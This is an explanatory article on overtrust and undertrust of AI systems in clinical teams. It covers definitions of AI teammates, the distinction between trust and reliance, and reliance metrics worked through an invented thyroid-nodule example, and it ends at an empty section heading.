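# Overtrust and undertrust in AI teammates in clinical decision-making

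## Clinical teams and what it means for an AI to join one

Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other hospital staff care for patients as a team. Each knows something about a patient that the rest do not, and a decision passes through several people before it reaches the patient. Hospitals are now adding AI systems to these teams. Many are clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians patient-specific information, risk scores or recommendations. Others run a machine or draft a treatment plan for discussion at a meeting. Broadly defined, an AI teammate is an AI system with some autonomy that contributes information, advice or actions to a goal it shares with at least one human.

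Staff who work with such a system have to decide many times a day whether to follow it. They can harm a patient by following it when it is wrong or by dismissing it when it is right. Which mistake a team makes, and whether anyone notices in time, depends a good deal on how the team works without AI.

### One patient, from admission to discharge

In an invented but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever, a cough and some confusion, and the doctors find pneumonia. During the night she gets worse and goes to intensive care, where a ventilator supports her breathing. She recovers and returns to the ward, but a chest scan has shown a mass in her lung. Specialists discuss the mass at a cancer meeting, and after two weeks she goes home.

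| Stage | Who knows what | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Nurse: vital signs and the daughter's account. Doctor: the examination | Emergency doctor | Nurse, who gives the antibiotics | Pharmacist checking the order; nurse checking for allergies |
| Night on the ward | Nurse, who sees her most often | Doctor on the rapid response team, after the nurse calls | The rapid response team | A nurse who calls again when the first call brings no help |
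| Intensive care | Nurses: changes from minute to minute. Doctors: the aims of treatment | Intensive care doctor | Nurses and doctors, who adjust the ventilator | The next shift, at handover |
| Ward round | Pharmacist: her medicines at home and how they interact. Nurse: which tablets she really swallows | Senior doctor | Junior doctor writes the order, nurse gives the drug | Pharmacist or nurse |
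| Cancer meeting | Radiologist: the scan. Pathologist: the biopsy. Surgeon and oncologist: what she could withstand | The specialists together | Her surgeon or oncologist | Any specialist present; the doctor who sees her afterwards |
| Discharge | Doctor: the course of the illness. Nurse and family: how she manages | Ward doctor | Pharmacist, nurse, then her family doctor | Pharmacist comparing the old and new drug lists; family doctor |

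Nobody in the table sees the whole patient. The daughter's remark that her mother was perfectly lucid yesterday may matter more than any blood test, and for an hour or so one nurse is the only member of staff who has heard it. Teams are not good at sharing such facts. *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) draws on a long line of research showing that group members talk more about what everybody already knows than about what only one of them knows, and that each confirmation makes the shared facts seem more certain. It helps if the members know who knows what (psychologists call this a transactive memory system), so that the doctor thinks to ask the pharmacist about the blood thinner.

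The last column also depends on people being willing to speak up, which means voicing a doubt or contrary information to teammates during care. Bienefeld and colleagues list the downsides as embarrassment, conflict and the fear of looking like a poor team player. Some training tries to reduce these downsides. TeamSTEPPS, a programme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes a "two-challenge rule". *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) explains that the rule requires anyone with a safety concern to voice it at least twice, and to take it higher if nobody acknowledges it.

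### The kinds of AI a team meets

AI could be used in every row of that table, and in several it already is. The most familiar kind is the alert or risk score. COMPOSER, a deep learning model in the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, continuously monitors more than 150 patient variables and alerts a nurse when the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is high. A system called TREWS does similar work in five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Yuh and colleagues point out that the alert starts a conversation. The nurse assesses the alert and contacts a physician, and the two decide whether to start treatment. Prospective evaluations found lower mortality and faster treatment when that sequence worked well. Other evidence shows that alert fatigue and mistrust can disrupt it.

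Treatment recommenders go further and propose what to do. Cancer care is one field where they are being tested. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, published in August 2026, evaluates one for tumour boards, as many hospitals call their cancer meetings. Such an evaluation is still some way short of routine use.

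Some devices act without waiting for anyone's agreement. Autovent, the ventilator that Bienefeld and colleagues studied with staff of a Swiss teaching hospital, uses the patient's carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation, lung mechanics and muscle activity to control each breath. It also weans the patient off support. Doctors and nurses used to do both jobs. The staff in the study had on average almost three years' experience with the device.

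Conversational large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions and reason in ordinary language, are harder to classify because a clinician can ask them almost anything. Related tools are already used on the wards. Yuh and colleagues describe software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The drafts are fluent and mostly accurate, so errors are easy to miss and someone has to check them line by line. To test medical advice, researchers at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, put 106 cases to both the tumour board and ChatGPT in a blinded, parallel comparison. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports moderate to high agreement between them. This agreement doesn't establish that ChatGPT's advice was right, and the model never joined the board's discussion.

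The newest AI team members are agents that take part in case conferences and carry out several steps of a task on their own. The University of Oxford announced one such system, TrustedMDT, in December 2025 in *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025). It addresses the shortage of time in cancer team meetings. A Cancer Research UK review found that teams often have less than two minutes to discuss each patient, and that gaps in the information postpone 7% of cases.

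TrustedMDT divides the preparation among three agents:

- The summarisation agent reads the health record, including radiology, pathology and biomarker tests, and writes a short summary.
- The staging agent works out how far the cancer has advanced, under the international AJCC/UICC standards.
- The treatment planning agent drafts recommendations. These rest on the NCCN and ESMO clinical guidelines, according to the project page, University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*.

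Each agent contains its own sub-agents, which have to cross-check their work against the patient's history. Clinicians reach the system through Microsoft Teams, which Oxford's cancer meetings already use. They can give it new information during the discussion and ask for the reasons behind a recommendation.

In the pilot's first phase, researchers compare the system's output on anonymous cases with expert decisions and physicians' preferences. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals try the system in simulated meetings. The University of Oxford says the human is the final decision-maker and that further studies are needed before the tool can be considered safe enough for clinical practice. The announcement predates any results, so it describes the designers' intentions but not how a cancer team behaves when agents take part in its meetings.

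### Which of these is a teammate?

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, define a human-AI team as at least one human working with at least one autonomous agent towards a common goal. The agent must be partly or highly self-governing in decision-making, adaptation or communication. Bienefeld and colleagues set three conditions: two or more humans interact with one or more AI agents; they depend on one another in workflow, goals and outcomes; and they contribute to shared team goals. A doctor alone with a chatbot can count as a team only under the first definition, because the second requires at least two humans.

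A drug alert, such as software warning a ward doctor that an antibiotic interacts with a patient's blood thinner, meets neither definition. The software applies a fixed rule, cannot adapt, and communicates only when the rule is triggered, so it has virtually no self-governance and fails the Schmutz test. It comes closer to meeting the other definition, since the doctor's next step depends on the alert and a safe prescription is surely a shared goal. It still fails because Bienefeld and colleagues reserve the term "AI agent" for systems that can learn from large amounts of data and take over tasks from human members. *Human control of AI systems* likewise warns against applying "teaming" to machines that cannot govern themselves, learn or adapt. A machine-learning alert such as COMPOSER is harder to exclude.

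The adaptive ventilator passes both tests, because it decides and adapts from breath to breath, and the work of the nurses and doctors depends on what it does. It was expected to pass the second test, since it is the AI agent in the study that supplies the definition. It still differs from most colleagues. Bienefeld and colleagues note that such agents cannot yet volunteer an assessment of a situation, so a human has to do this for them.

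Whether an LLM in a case conference counts as a teammate depends more on how the meeting uses it than on the model. In Hyderabad, ChatGPT worked in parallel with the board, and nobody's work depended on its answers, so there was no team under either definition. If the same model were in the room, and the oncologist could mention the patient's failing kidneys and get a different recommendation, it would show at least some capacity to adapt. If the specialists also built their discussion on its summary, the workflow would be interdependent too. TrustedMDT aims for both adaptation and interdependence.

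Some researchers set a stricter standard. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes O'Neill and colleagues, who hold that there is no human-AI team unless the humans recognise the AI as a member. By that standard, whether a ventilator is part of an intensive care team would depend on whether the nurses see it as a member, and two nurses might well disagree.

Because the word "team" is used loosely, much of the research on human-AI teams is about one person working with one AI, whereas a ward round involves several people. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found that 34 paired one human with one AI. In 18 studies, the human's role was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. They labelled only one study as healthcare. Schmutz and colleagues also think that many AI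 "team members" in experiments are really tools.

### The dispute over the word

People who work on clinical AI disagree about whether "teammate" is a good word for it. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue for the term in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*. They consider an AI that makes recommendations, flags disagreement and adapts to the team's decisions an active participant, and they argue that clinicians need practice in working with it as well as in using it.

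Yuh and colleagues make a more careful case for "colleague". They grant that an AI holds no licence, does not understand what it writes and cannot bear accountability, and base their argument on how people behave around it. Staff cite the algorithm, defer to it or override it in the middle of a conversation, and its output can shift authority from one person to another. Training that treats AI as one more stethoscope leaves this out. They think the metaphor is worth keeping only if it makes AI easier to question. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) go further in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, writing that AI should count as a genuine teammate and no longer as a tool. They write this in the introduction to their review of 104 studies, and it is not one of the review's findings.

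The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman takes the opposite view. His *Human Centered AI* (2021) rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes his plea to speak of "powerful tool-like appliances" instead of autonomous teammates. Cabitza and Natali (2022), in *Open, multiple, adjunct*, turn this into a working rule. The AI should be an "adjunct" that a clinician or small team consults for a second opinion only after making and registering a decision. The order matters because groups that see an AI's answer first often start by discussing it, as Natali, Marconi and colleagues point out in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a case that fits the rule, in which a Duke University team tested a tool that looks for swelling and microbleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients.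 Expert radiologists found more of these subtle spots with its help, but it also raised false alarms, and the team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first.

The other worry is that if staff feel the AI carries part of the responsibility, some of it ends up with nobody. In the interviews behind *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most doctors said that responsibility stays with them and the team, though there was also concern that doctors may in future feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI. Designers and developers outside medicine share this concern. One says in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) that once the system feels like a collaborator, it is no longer obvious who owns the outcome. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a technology company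 that had placed a proactive agent in more than 20 teams, and found a sense that the agent should earn autonomy gradually. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* raises a similar objection to the word "trust", which it reserves for moral agents, and recommends talking about a tool's reliability instead.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Yuh and colleagues want accountability to stay human as firmly as Cabitza and Natali do. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) place AI systems on a spectrum from simple instruments to dynamic partners, and state explicitly that "teammate" implies no human-like agency. The open question is whether the word makes staff more or less willing to challenge the machine. Yuh and colleagues offer a viewpoint on this and Cabitza and Natali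 a design argument, but an experiment that changed only the label would do more to settle it than either.

The adjunct rule also suits only some tasks. It works for a brain scan or a cancer meeting, where clinicians can decide first and look at the AI's output afterwards. But a sepsis alert is most useful before anyone has thought of sepsis, and clinicians cannot record a decision before each breath a ventilator delivers.

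### Two ways to misjudge an AI

Clinical staff can trust an AI system too much or too little, whatever they call it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a routine encounter in which either error could occur. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

Overtrust is trusting the AI more than its ability on the task justifies. Suppose the doctor was right that the nodule is a cyst. Overtrust would lead the doctor to abandon that judgement and order a biopsy the patient doesn't need.

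Undertrust is trusting the AI less than its ability warrants. For example, an undertrusting doctor might dismiss the AI's flag on a cancerous nodule and send the patient home untreated.

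## Trust, reliance and how each can be misplaced

Many researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, to avoid confusing the two. An endocrinologist who orders a needless thyroid biopsy on an AI tool's advice may not trust the tool at all. The clinic may be running an hour late, or the doctor may dread having to explain later why a cancer warning went unheeded. An observer might still attribute the decision to overtrust.

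### An attitude and a behaviour

A widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. A doctor who could check every recommendation instantly and without effort would not need trust. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the agent's advice. An observer can record reliance directly, but can only infer trust or ask about it.

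Researchers differ on where to separate trust from reliance. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, mention a compilation of more than 300 definitions of trust. They define trust in medicine as a clinician's willingness to adopt and rely on a system's recommendations despite having little ability to monitor the system, which makes trust an intention. Lee and See place trust one step earlier, as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. They worry that anyone who equates trust with the intention or the action will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

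*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a doctor who thinks poorly of the software that suggests antibiotics might still accept its suggestion because eleven patients are waiting and she doesn't have ten minutes to check it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. Another doctor might think the software is excellent but never open it because it requires a separate login. Lee and See describe operators much like this doctor, who trust the automation but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

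*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital would therefore be unwise to treat staff survey answers about an AI system as a record of how staff use it.

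Calibrated trust lies between overtrust and undertrust, and matches what the system can do. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This matters a good deal in medicine. Suppose an AI tool reads chest scans very well in adults and badly in children. A radiologist who trusts it moderately for everybody may be about right on average, but will overtrust it with every child and undertrust it with every adult. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function. A team might reasonably trust a language model to summarise a patient's history but not to calculate a dose.

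### Several routes to the same error

Suppose a dosing tool recommends the standard dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The ward doctor had intended to prescribe a lower dose but follows the tool's advice instead. Whatever the reason, this is over-reliance in the strictest sense, because the doctor abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice.

One possible cause is overtrust, where the doctor wrongly believes that the tool allows for kidney function. Another is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. In this case, the doctor would normally look up the latest kidney results but doesn't because a recommendation is already on the screen. Complacency is a failure to keep monitoring something that usually works, as when a pharmacist who used to check recommendations carefully only glances at them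 after months of good ones. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

Anchoring is more general than any of these because it can occur without a machine. The first figure a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it, so a doctor who sees the standard dose may not reduce it enough. Anchoring can also weaken the influence of the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may anchor on their own first guess.

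Researchers have not always distinguished between these ideas. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that early work used "automation bias" and "automation-induced complacency" for the same phenomenon. But the difference matters in practice. If a hospital tells its doctors that the tool ignores kidney function, it may correct their overtrust, but it will do less for a doctor who already knows this and has stopped checking.

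The opposite error is under-reliance, which means keeping a wrong judgement when the advice was right, as when a pharmacist dismisses a correct drug warning and lets a dangerous order stand. She may undertrust the software, thinking it less accurate than it is. She may also show algorithm aversion, avoiding the software after seeing it make one glaring mistake, even though it still errs less than the alternative. Or she may have barely read the warning because she had already dismissed sixty others that day. This is alert fatigue, and it reflects the earlier warnings more than her opinion of this one. Wong and colleagues report that frequent, unspecific alerts cause both fatigue and low trust, and that clinicians override many medication warnings, which researchers have linked to prescribing errors and harm.

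Justified scepticism can lead to under-reliance without undertrust. If nineteen in twenty alerts of a certain type need no action, a pharmacist can reasonably expect the next one to need none. But if she acts on that expectation every time, she will miss the one in twenty that does. Her trust is already about right, so the remedy is a better alert.

### The same words for different things

Papers on this subject use the same terms differently. Shaikh and Eppich define overtrust as accepting AI advice without adequate scrutiny, and undertrust as rejecting advice that is clinically useful. Both terms describe what a clinician does, so they are closer to reliance than to an attitude. They define overreliance as seeking or following AI input even when it adds no value. By that definition, a doctor who asks a language model for a dose she knows by heart is over-relying on it even if the answer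 is correct. Under the stricter definition she is not, because she hasn't given up a correct judgement.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "overreliance" to mean relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities. This includes both giving it a task it should not have and accepting a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three different schemes for classifying the same behaviour. When a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it, this is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

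The safest practice is to use "overtrust" and "undertrust" only for attitudes and "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" only for behaviour, and to check what two figures measure before comparing them.

### What happens when clinician and AI disagree

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people make a decision twice. The person judges the case alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, applied this to a medical task, in which 46 lay participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right, a person who then settles on one of the two can produce four outcomes:

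- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switches. This is correct AI reliance.
- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person does not switch. This is under-reliance.
- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person holds firm. This is correct self-reliance.
- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switches. This is over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two ratios, each running from 0 to 1:

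- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases in which the human was wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases in which the human was right and the AI wrong.

A person with a score of 1 on both takes all the advice that would correct a mistake and refuses all the advice that would cause one. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will manage this, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a human could spot.

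Both ratios leave out cases in which the human and the AI agree from the start. If a doctor thinks a nodule is benign, the AI's output is "benign" and the doctor records "benign", nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or would have recorded the same thing without it. Leaving these cases out is sensible, but it means that neither ratio captures the harm an AI might do by confirming a doctor's mistake and making her more certain of it.

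The two-step procedure has other weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI is involved. The first judgement may also lose its independence, as Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence what participants thought before they saw the next piece of advice. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use the procedure, because without a first judgement researchers cannot tell what the advice changed.

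### A hundred nodules

In an invented example, a clinician and an AI tool each classify 100 thyroid nodules as suspicious or benign. The clinician goes first, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision.

| First judgement and AI advice | Cases | What the clinician does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | Keeps the judgement | 65 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the judgement | 0 |
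| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 12, does not switch in 8 | 12 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | Holds firm in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. The clinician alone would have been right in 75 cases (65 + 10) and the AI alone in 85 (65 + 20). Together they are right in 84 (65 + 12 + 7).

The advice corrected twelve of the clinician's mistakes and caused three new ones, a net gain of nine. But the pair still did slightly worse than the AI alone, because she overrode it correctly seven times and wrongly eight times. Schoeffer and colleagues' equations show that the human improves on the AI only if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones.

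The pair therefore falls short of complementarity, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues require the pair to beat both the human and the AI, while Schoeffer and colleagues require it to beat only the AI. At 84% correct, the pair fails both tests, though two more correct decisions would have been enough.

Other measures give quite different impressions of the same clinician. Raees and Papangelis describe the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Her agreement fraction is 85%, although in 70 of those 85 cases she had the same answer before seeing the AI's. Her switch fraction, the share of all decisions that she changed after seeing the advice, is 15%. Both measures count good and bad advice alike.

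The measured rate of over-reliance depends on which cases are counted. An older and still common method counts every wrong recommendation that the person ends up agreeing with. The AI was wrong in 15 cases and the clinician's final answer matched it in 8, so by this method she over-relied 53% of the time. Under the strict measure, she over-relied in 3 of 10 cases, or 30%. The older method gives a lower rate for under-reliance, with 8 of the AI's 85 correct recommendations (about 9%), compared with 8 of 20 (40%) under the strict measure. A reader who compares two studies without checking which method each used could conclude that one group of doctors relied on the AI's wrong advice far more than the other, even though both behaved identically.

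When advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the AI puts it at 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it entirely. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, this captures partial reliance. However, it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and a weight of 0.25 may be far too much or far too little reliance, depending on which estimate was nearer the truth.

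### Is over-reliance always a mistake?

The answer looks obvious until one compares the clinician with some simpler strategies on the same 100 nodules.

| Strategy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Always follow the AI | 1 | 0 | 85% |
| The clinician in the example | 0.60 | 0.70 | 84% |
| Follow the AI exactly when it is right | 1 | 1 | 95% |

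A clinician who always follows the AI abandons their own correct judgement in all ten cases where only the AI was wrong. By the strict measure, this is total over-reliance, but it still scores 85%, one percentage point more than the clinician who thought about each disagreement and resisted most of the bad advice.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways of grading a person's reliance on AI advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if, given what the person knew, the AI was more likely to be right than the person was. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare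 case where it fails, this counts as over-reliance when graded by outcome, though most people would call it a good decision with an unlucky result.

The same defence may work for the nodules, depending on whether the clinician can tell when the AI is right in the 30 cases where they disagree. The AI is right in 20 of these and the clinician in the other ten. If she can't tell the two groups apart, her best policy is to follow the AI in all 30. Ten patients will then get a wrong answer that she originally had right, but she had no way of knowing which ten. Schemmer and colleagues similarly say that when AI errors are purely random, a person should always go with whichever of the two, human or AI, performs better on average.

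Now suppose that eight of the ten nodules that only the clinician got right come from an old ultrasound machine, as do two of the twenty that only the AI got right. A clinician who knows this pattern can keep her own judgment on images from the old machine and follow the AI on the rest. She will be right in 8 + 18 = 26 of the 30 disagreements and in 91 of the 100 cases overall, which is better than either could do alone. For her, following the AI on images from the old machine is a bad policy, even in the two cases where the AI is right. Her rule still leaves two cases of over-reliance and two of under-reliance, which she could not reasonably have avoided.

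Over-reliance in the strict sense is therefore always a bad outcome, but it is a mistake only if the clinician had some way of knowing better. This does not justify always following the AI. Fok and Weld note that a policy based only on the AI's past performance can never produce complementarity. A doctor who always follows the AI adds nothing to its decisions and catches none of its errors, even if the hospital keeps the doctor in the process for that purpose. Any policy also depends on a sound estimate of whether the clinician or the AI is more often right, and the pair may perform worse if the clinician's estimate is wrong.

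*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a contradiction in published experiments. A human-AI team often scores below the AI alone, which suggests that the human should have followed the AI more. Yet the researchers who ran these experiments trace the loss mainly to humans accepting wrong advice, and report over-reliance. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by defining reliance as the probability that the human follows the AI when the two disagree, and comparing it with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information.

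If the images held enough information to settle every disagreement, the rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of 30 cases and reach 95% accuracy. The clinician in the example followed it in 15, rightly in 12 and wrongly in three. On this definition she under-relies on the AI, even though the strict measure counts those three cases as over-reliance. The method also splits the 11-point gap between her 84% accuracy and the ideal 95% into two parts. If she had followed the AI in 15 cases and been right to do so every time, she would have scored 90%. She therefore lost five points by following it too seldom and six by choosing the wrong cases. A hospital could try to recover the five points by telling her how accurate the AI is. To recover the other six, she would need some way of recognising when it fails.

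### When one error costs more than another

All of these figures count every wrong answer equally, but errors in medicine are seldom equally bad. A needless biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk, while a missed cancer can kill. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoffs, so that a serious error counts for more than a trivial one.

Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a needless biopsy (an arbitrary figure). Suppose also that when only the clinician is right, the AI has missed a cancer, and when only the AI is right, the clinician has raised a false alarm. Leaving aside the five nodules that both get wrong, always following the AI means missing ten cancers, which is as harmful as 100 needless biopsies. The clinician who weighs each disagreement misses three cancers and orders eight needless biopsies, which together are as harmful as 38 needless biopsies, so she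 does much less harm despite being one point less accurate.

If instead the AI raises false alarms and the clinician overlooks cancers, the result reverses. Always following the AI now results in a total harm of 10, from ten needless biopsies, and the clinician's own approach results in 83. Her two ratios are the same in both versions. A team deciding how far to follow a system therefore needs to know which kind of error it tends to make as well as how often it errs. Fok and Weld describe a policy based on this knowledge, which is to accept positive findings from an AI that hardly ever gives false positives and scrutinize only its negative ones.

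### What the ratios leave out

The nodule example is simple because the clinician and the AI answer the same question and only two answers are possible. Much clinical work is nothing like that, and Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *Over-Relying on Reliance*, that research has suffered as a result. Drawing on their own studies and other influential ones, they criticize evaluations of clinical AI for concentrating on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task (TRAP).

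Sivaraman and colleagues object partly because clinicians rarely accept or reject advice whole. They may adopt one element of a treatment recommendation and drop another, depending on how urgent the case is. Lee and See had already conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as a yes-or-no choice simplifies the discussion. Sivaraman and colleagues also think the experimental set-up can be unrealistic. A system that doctors take seriously as a second opinion in a study may be useless on the ward if its output appears after they have entered the order.

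They also argue that wrong advice may sometimes help a patient. Some experiments conclude that an incorrect AI diagnosis "misled" the clinicians, but on a real ward the same diagnosis might have led them to run another test or bring a follow-up appointment forward. An experiment that ends when the clinician ticks a box would miss this benefit, and reliance ratios don't count it. Both also leave out uses that nobody designed the system for. Clinicians can use an AI's explanation to talk a patient through a decision or to justify it to a colleague, and other systems retrieve information or help to coordinate a team from several specialties.

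Fok and Weld add that, even on simple tasks, people who rely on an AI equally well can differ widely in accuracy. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with 80% and 50% accuracy. Both get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They follow it when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery ends up at 82% accuracy and Blake at 55%, so a patient would still have reason to prefer that Avery read their scan.

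Still, Sivaraman and colleagues say they don't want to abandon these measures entirely, and there is a strong case for keeping them, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a clinician relies on the AI too much or too little. A second clinician who switched to the AI's answer in 19 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in all ten where only she was right, would also score 84% on the hundred nodules. Her relative AI reliance would be 0.95 and her relative self-reliance 0. She accepts nearly all the AI's advice, while the first clinician rejects too much good advice, so a training course that helped one could easily make the other worse. Schoeffer and colleagues argue more generally that two interventions can look equally effective although one leads people to override the AI more and the other less.

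The measures also distinguish wrong decisions that the human would have made anyway from those that the AI led the human to make, a difference that Schemmer and colleagues stress and that matters ethically. In the example, three patients were harmed who would not have been if the clinician had decided alone. Even if the system is useful for explaining a diagnosis to a patient, the diagnosis still has to be right.

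Ibrahim and colleagues want the measurement of over-reliance to become more central, at least for large language models. These models write fluently and often confidently whether or not they are correct, and their answers can be partly right, which makes it harder to tell what a clinician accepted. That difficulty is a reason to improve the measures. Existing measures also need testing on clinicians, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on lay participants.

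Like the adjunct rule, the ratios suit only tasks in which clinicians can decide before they see the AI's output. The task must also have a correct answer, as choosing a drug dose usually does and summarizing a patient's notes does not. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest more realistic experiments, such as letting radiologists write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. Researchers could still compare the text before and after the advice to see whether a correct finding had disappeared.

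## Overtrust: accepting wrong advice

Doctors accepted wrong answers from machines long before language models existed. Many electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, print an automatic interpretation beside the trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases, describes a study of automatic readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Although clinicians could have checked the trace themselves, they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that the patient did not need.

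### How a wrong answer takes over

Suppose a 68-year-old man arrives at an emergency department breathless, with swollen ankles and a hazy chest X-ray. The doctor first suspects heart failure, which is correct, but the AI tool's output is "pneumonia". The man also cracked a rib in a fall last week but hasn't mentioned it.

Overtrust first leads the doctor to skip a check. Without the tool, the doctor would have ordered a blood test for strain on the heart, but the test seems less pressing with an answer already on the screen. A little extra effort can be enough to put people off checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

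Anchoring comes next. The doctor had thought pneumonia unlikely, but now she starts from the tool's answer and adjusts away from it, probably not far enough. The answer also affects how she reads other findings, such as haze on an X-ray, which can be fluid or infection, and a temperature of 37.6°C, which may or may not matter. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suggest that a diagnosis supplied in advance directs doctors' attention to the features that agree with it. She therefore pays less attention to the swollen ankles, which don't fit the tool's diagnosis.

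She prescribes antibiotics and withholds the drugs that would have cleared the fluid. This is an error of commission, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines as adopting incorrect output without critical evaluation. She also misses the cracked rib, because the tool marked nothing there and she didn't look. This is an error of omission, which means failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it.

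Evidence from breast screening suggests that experts also make errors of omission. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader may take an unmarked area to be clear. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught without the software. Most experiments on wrong advice measure errors of commission, perhaps because researchers can show clinicians a wrong diagnosis and count how many adopt it. Omission is harder to study because the absence of a mark acts as advice only if the clinician takes it to mean that nothing is there.

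### Does it matter who gave the advice?

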